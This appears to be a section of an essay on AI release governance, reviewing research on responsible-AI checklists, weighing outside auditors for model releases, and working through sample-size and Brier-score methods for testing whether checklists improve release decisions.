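Researchers have studied checklists in AI work directly, but there is almost no evidence on whether they improve decisions. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) held 14 interviews and 27 workshops with a total of 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They drafted a checklist to help teams find out whether a system would treat some groups of people worse than others, and revised it after practitioners commented on it. The checklist covers six stages, from the first idea to after launch.

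The practitioners said fairness work mostly depended on individuals who happened to care about it. These people worried about their careers and being seen as troublemakers. One said that with no set point for raising concerns, "you can only do it by being this annoying squeaky wheel". Many hoped a checklist would make objections routine. One participant said this had happened with accessibility for disabled users. Teams at first released products despite accessibility problems, but those problems began to block releases after the company introduced formal checks.

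Madaio and colleagues' findings support the idea that a checklist protects people with doubts, but they only show what practitioners expect. Madaio and colleagues did not measure their checklist's effect on any product. They also recruited largely through personal contacts and social media, so their volunteers probably cared more about fairness than the average engineer, who would also have to use the list.

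Some participants were also wary of checklists because they had seen colleagues complete one for security and wrongly conclude that their software was secure. Others expected teams to game any numerical threshold, so the final checklist has none and instead prompts teams to define and discuss their own criteria. This probably encourages better conversations, but it makes the answers harder for an administrator to judge and lets teams choose criteria they will meet.

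Adapting the list raises a similar difficulty. Practitioners wanted to tailor it to their products, and Madaio and colleagues give a good reason from aviation. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that airlines seldom adapted the checklists aircraft manufacturers had written, and that pilots skipped or merged items they considered redundant. In a later study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues also warn that general-purpose lists can be too vague to use. However, the participants expected product managers to do the tailoring, and a product manager usually belongs to the recommending team. A sensible rule would let the team add questions but require the administrator's consent to remove any.

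*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an abundance of checklists and impact-assessment templates available to companies, including one that Microsoft provides for reviews before release. Most tests of these have been small. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), for example, used a generic template as a baseline and had 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts evaluate a completed report. A test like this can show whether those 13 people find a report clear and useful, but not whether the report would change what a company builds or releases.

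*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on 27 tools, such as software kits, workshop guides and documentation templates. Most evaluations tested whether people found a tool easy to use, and few tested whether it changed how anyone developed AI. They also tended to study individuals rather than teams. The sample was chosen for variety and was not representative, but a later, larger review found much the same gap in the research.

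*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Practitioners in the more recent studies were more aware of the risks, and their companies had more specialised staff and more routine documentation. Some companies judged staff partly on the quality of their documentation. This could improve fidelity or just produce longer documents, and practitioners in some of the studies feared that documentation would become a compliance exercise.

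The review also found that companies in finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Ontario's rule on surgical checklists had a similar gap because it did not require training.

### Outside auditors as administrators

Appointing an outside auditor is one way to make the administrator independent. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outsiders see a developer's confidential records, interview its staff and check whether its safety claims are true. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models and would presumably gain from more demand for audits, but the arguments still deserve attention.

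An auditor's pay and promotion do not depend on the model's release date, and an outsider may notice assumptions that everyone inside the company shares. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American governments' AI testing bodies found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. They also suggest that developers may prepare better if they expect an independent review. The Colombian loan committees prepared better when they expected a credit score.

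Auditors who work with several developers also see more decisions than any one committee. They could warn one developer about a failure at another, which would help a lot because each developer has few releases to learn from.

The main argument against auditors is that they may not stay independent. Auditing firms that earned much of their revenue from a few large clients failed to prevent the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. There are few frontier developers, so an AI auditor that lost one as a client could lose a large share of its income. Evaluators also rely on developers for access to the models. An auditor may therefore be reluctant to recommend against a release, for the same reason that Thiokol's executives were reluctant to disappoint NASA.

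To weaken this dependence, a regulator or an industry fund could pay the auditor, and someone other than the developer could choose it. Norway partly takes the choice away from ministries by restricting them to a list of approved consultants.

Another objection is that a quick audit may check very little. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and largely accept what the company tells them, so they can't detect whether its practice differs from its documents. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence. They can, for example, repeat the company's tests and confirm that it followed its own release procedure. The two highest levels, meant to detect deliberate concealment, are not yet feasible.

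By rough estimates, the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. These fees are small for a company that would lose $10 million from a month's delay, as in the earlier example, but a two-month delay would cost it $20 million. Developers could reduce the delay by having auditors work between launches on things that change slowly, such as who has the power to stop a release. Shortly before release, the auditors would then only need to check the new model's evidence. They would also need to return afterwards, because a change to the model can make their conclusions out of date within days or weeks.

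Auditors could work for the government instead. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting before release, either by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation or by licensed private firms. At the estimated prices, the centre's entire $15 million budget would pay for 25 to 50 audits at the lowest level.

Sexton points out that private auditors could become rubber stamps if the developers pay them, while a government body could be slow or act for political reasons. In June 2026 the US government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after another company reported a way round its safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton proposes that decisions to block or release a model be temporary and reversible where possible, which would limit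 the damage from a mistaken or political refusal. This would help less after a mistaken approval of a model with published weights.

Having an auditor leaves open who decides whether to release a model. Sexton notes that two recent proposals in Congress would license private auditors without requiring anybody to decide, before release, whether to block the model. An auditor seems best suited to choosing the questions, checking the answers and reporting any refusal to answer. A private firm has no obvious authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

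### How many releases a trial would need

A developer could in principle settle some of these arguments with a randomised trial. It would first define a bad release, for example as one that it withdraws or that causes a serious incident within six months. It would then randomly assign proposed releases to its usual review, with or without an added checklist.

Suppose that 20% of releases are bad without the checklist and 10% with it. The number of decisions needed in each group is

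n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level on a two-sided test, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, n is 199. At 20 releases a year, the two groups together would take about 20 years.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the checklist would halve the failure rate, and only approved models have outcomes to count. Rarer failures would take much longer to study. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, the developer would need about 2,300 releases in each group, which would take roughly 230 years.

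If five developers each contributed 20 releases a year, the first trial would take four years. The developers would have to agree on what counts as a bad release and report their own failures honestly, which would be difficult for competitors. By the end of the trial, both the models and the checklist would probably be very different.

### Faster tests

A quicker method is to have separate panels judge the same evidence, as in the test suggested earlier for the Mediating Assessments Protocol. The developer prepares a file like the one its release committee would see and randomly assigns reviewers to panels with or without the checklist. If the panels with the checklist agree more closely than those without it, that would suggest the checklist reduces noise. They could still agree on the wrong answer, so the developer also needs files for which it knows the right answer.

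Researchers can test a checklist by planting flaws in the files that release panels review. For example, they might alter a file so that the safety tests used an earlier version of the model, or remove a tester's objection from the summary while leaving it in an appendix. They then count how many flaws each panel finds. They should also include files without planted flaws, because a panel that objects to everything will find every flaw. Whoever plants the flaws should not have seen the checklist, because they may otherwise plant exactly the flaws it covers and make the test circular.

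Suppose that panels find 40% of the flaws without the checklist and 60% with it. The same formula gives 97 flaws per group, so with five flaws in each file, 20 panels per group would be enough if the results were independent. They won't be, because a careful panel will tend to find several. With m flaws per panel and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

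If ρ is 0.2, this is 1.8, and the developer needs 35 panels per group. With two groups and three reviewers per panel, that is 210 reviewers. This is a large exercise, but several developers could share it and finish within weeks.

Such tests share the usual weakness of laboratory experiments because no real product is at stake. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also search harder for flaws than they would in a hurried review before a launch. A developer could reduce this problem by occasionally planting a flaw in a real review, provided that someone outside the committee records it and reveals it before the decision takes effect.

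Forecasts let a committee learn from real releases without waiting for 199 of them. Before each release, reviewers state the probability of specific incidents, such as somebody publishing a way around the safeguards within 30 days. The Brier score measures the accuracy of these forecasts as the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the incident happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

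Imagine two panels that forecast incidents for the same five releases, of which only the fifth has one:

| Release | Incident? | Forecast with checklist | Squared gap | Forecast without | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
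| Brier score | | | 0.062 | | 0.132 |

The panel with the checklist scores better because it gave the incident a much higher probability. But five releases are far too few to rely on. If the fifth release had gone well, the scores would have been 0.102 with the checklist and 0.012 without it, and the panel without it would have looked better.

An attraction of the Brier score is that reviewers can't expect to improve it by exaggerating. If a reviewer believes that the true probability is q but states p, her expected score is

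(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what she says, and the first is smallest when she states her real belief. This assumes she cares about her score. A member of the recommending team may care more about getting the model released, so the forecasts should come from people who gain nothing from the decision.

Having both panels forecast the same releases removes much of the luck from the comparison, since they face the same events. Asking ten questions about each release would give 200 forecasts a year instead of 20, although answers about the same release will tend to be correlated. Only one panel needs to advise on the decision, and both should forecast after the developer has chosen its safeguards. Otherwise, a warning that prevents an incident by prompting a better safeguard would count as a bad forecast.

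Scoring a committee's forecasts works best for fairly common incidents. A committee may become very good at predicting minor failures and still miss a catastrophe, and its Brier score would be almost the same whether it had put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Planted flaws are a better test of whether a committee notices the warning signs of a disaster, because researchers can put those signs in a file without waiting for a disaster to happen.

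Companies may also dislike keeping such forecasts. If a committee recorded a 20% chance of a serious incident and released the model anyway, a court might later ask why. An outside auditor could hold the individual forecasts and publish only the average scores, but the forecasts might still be used in a lawsuit.
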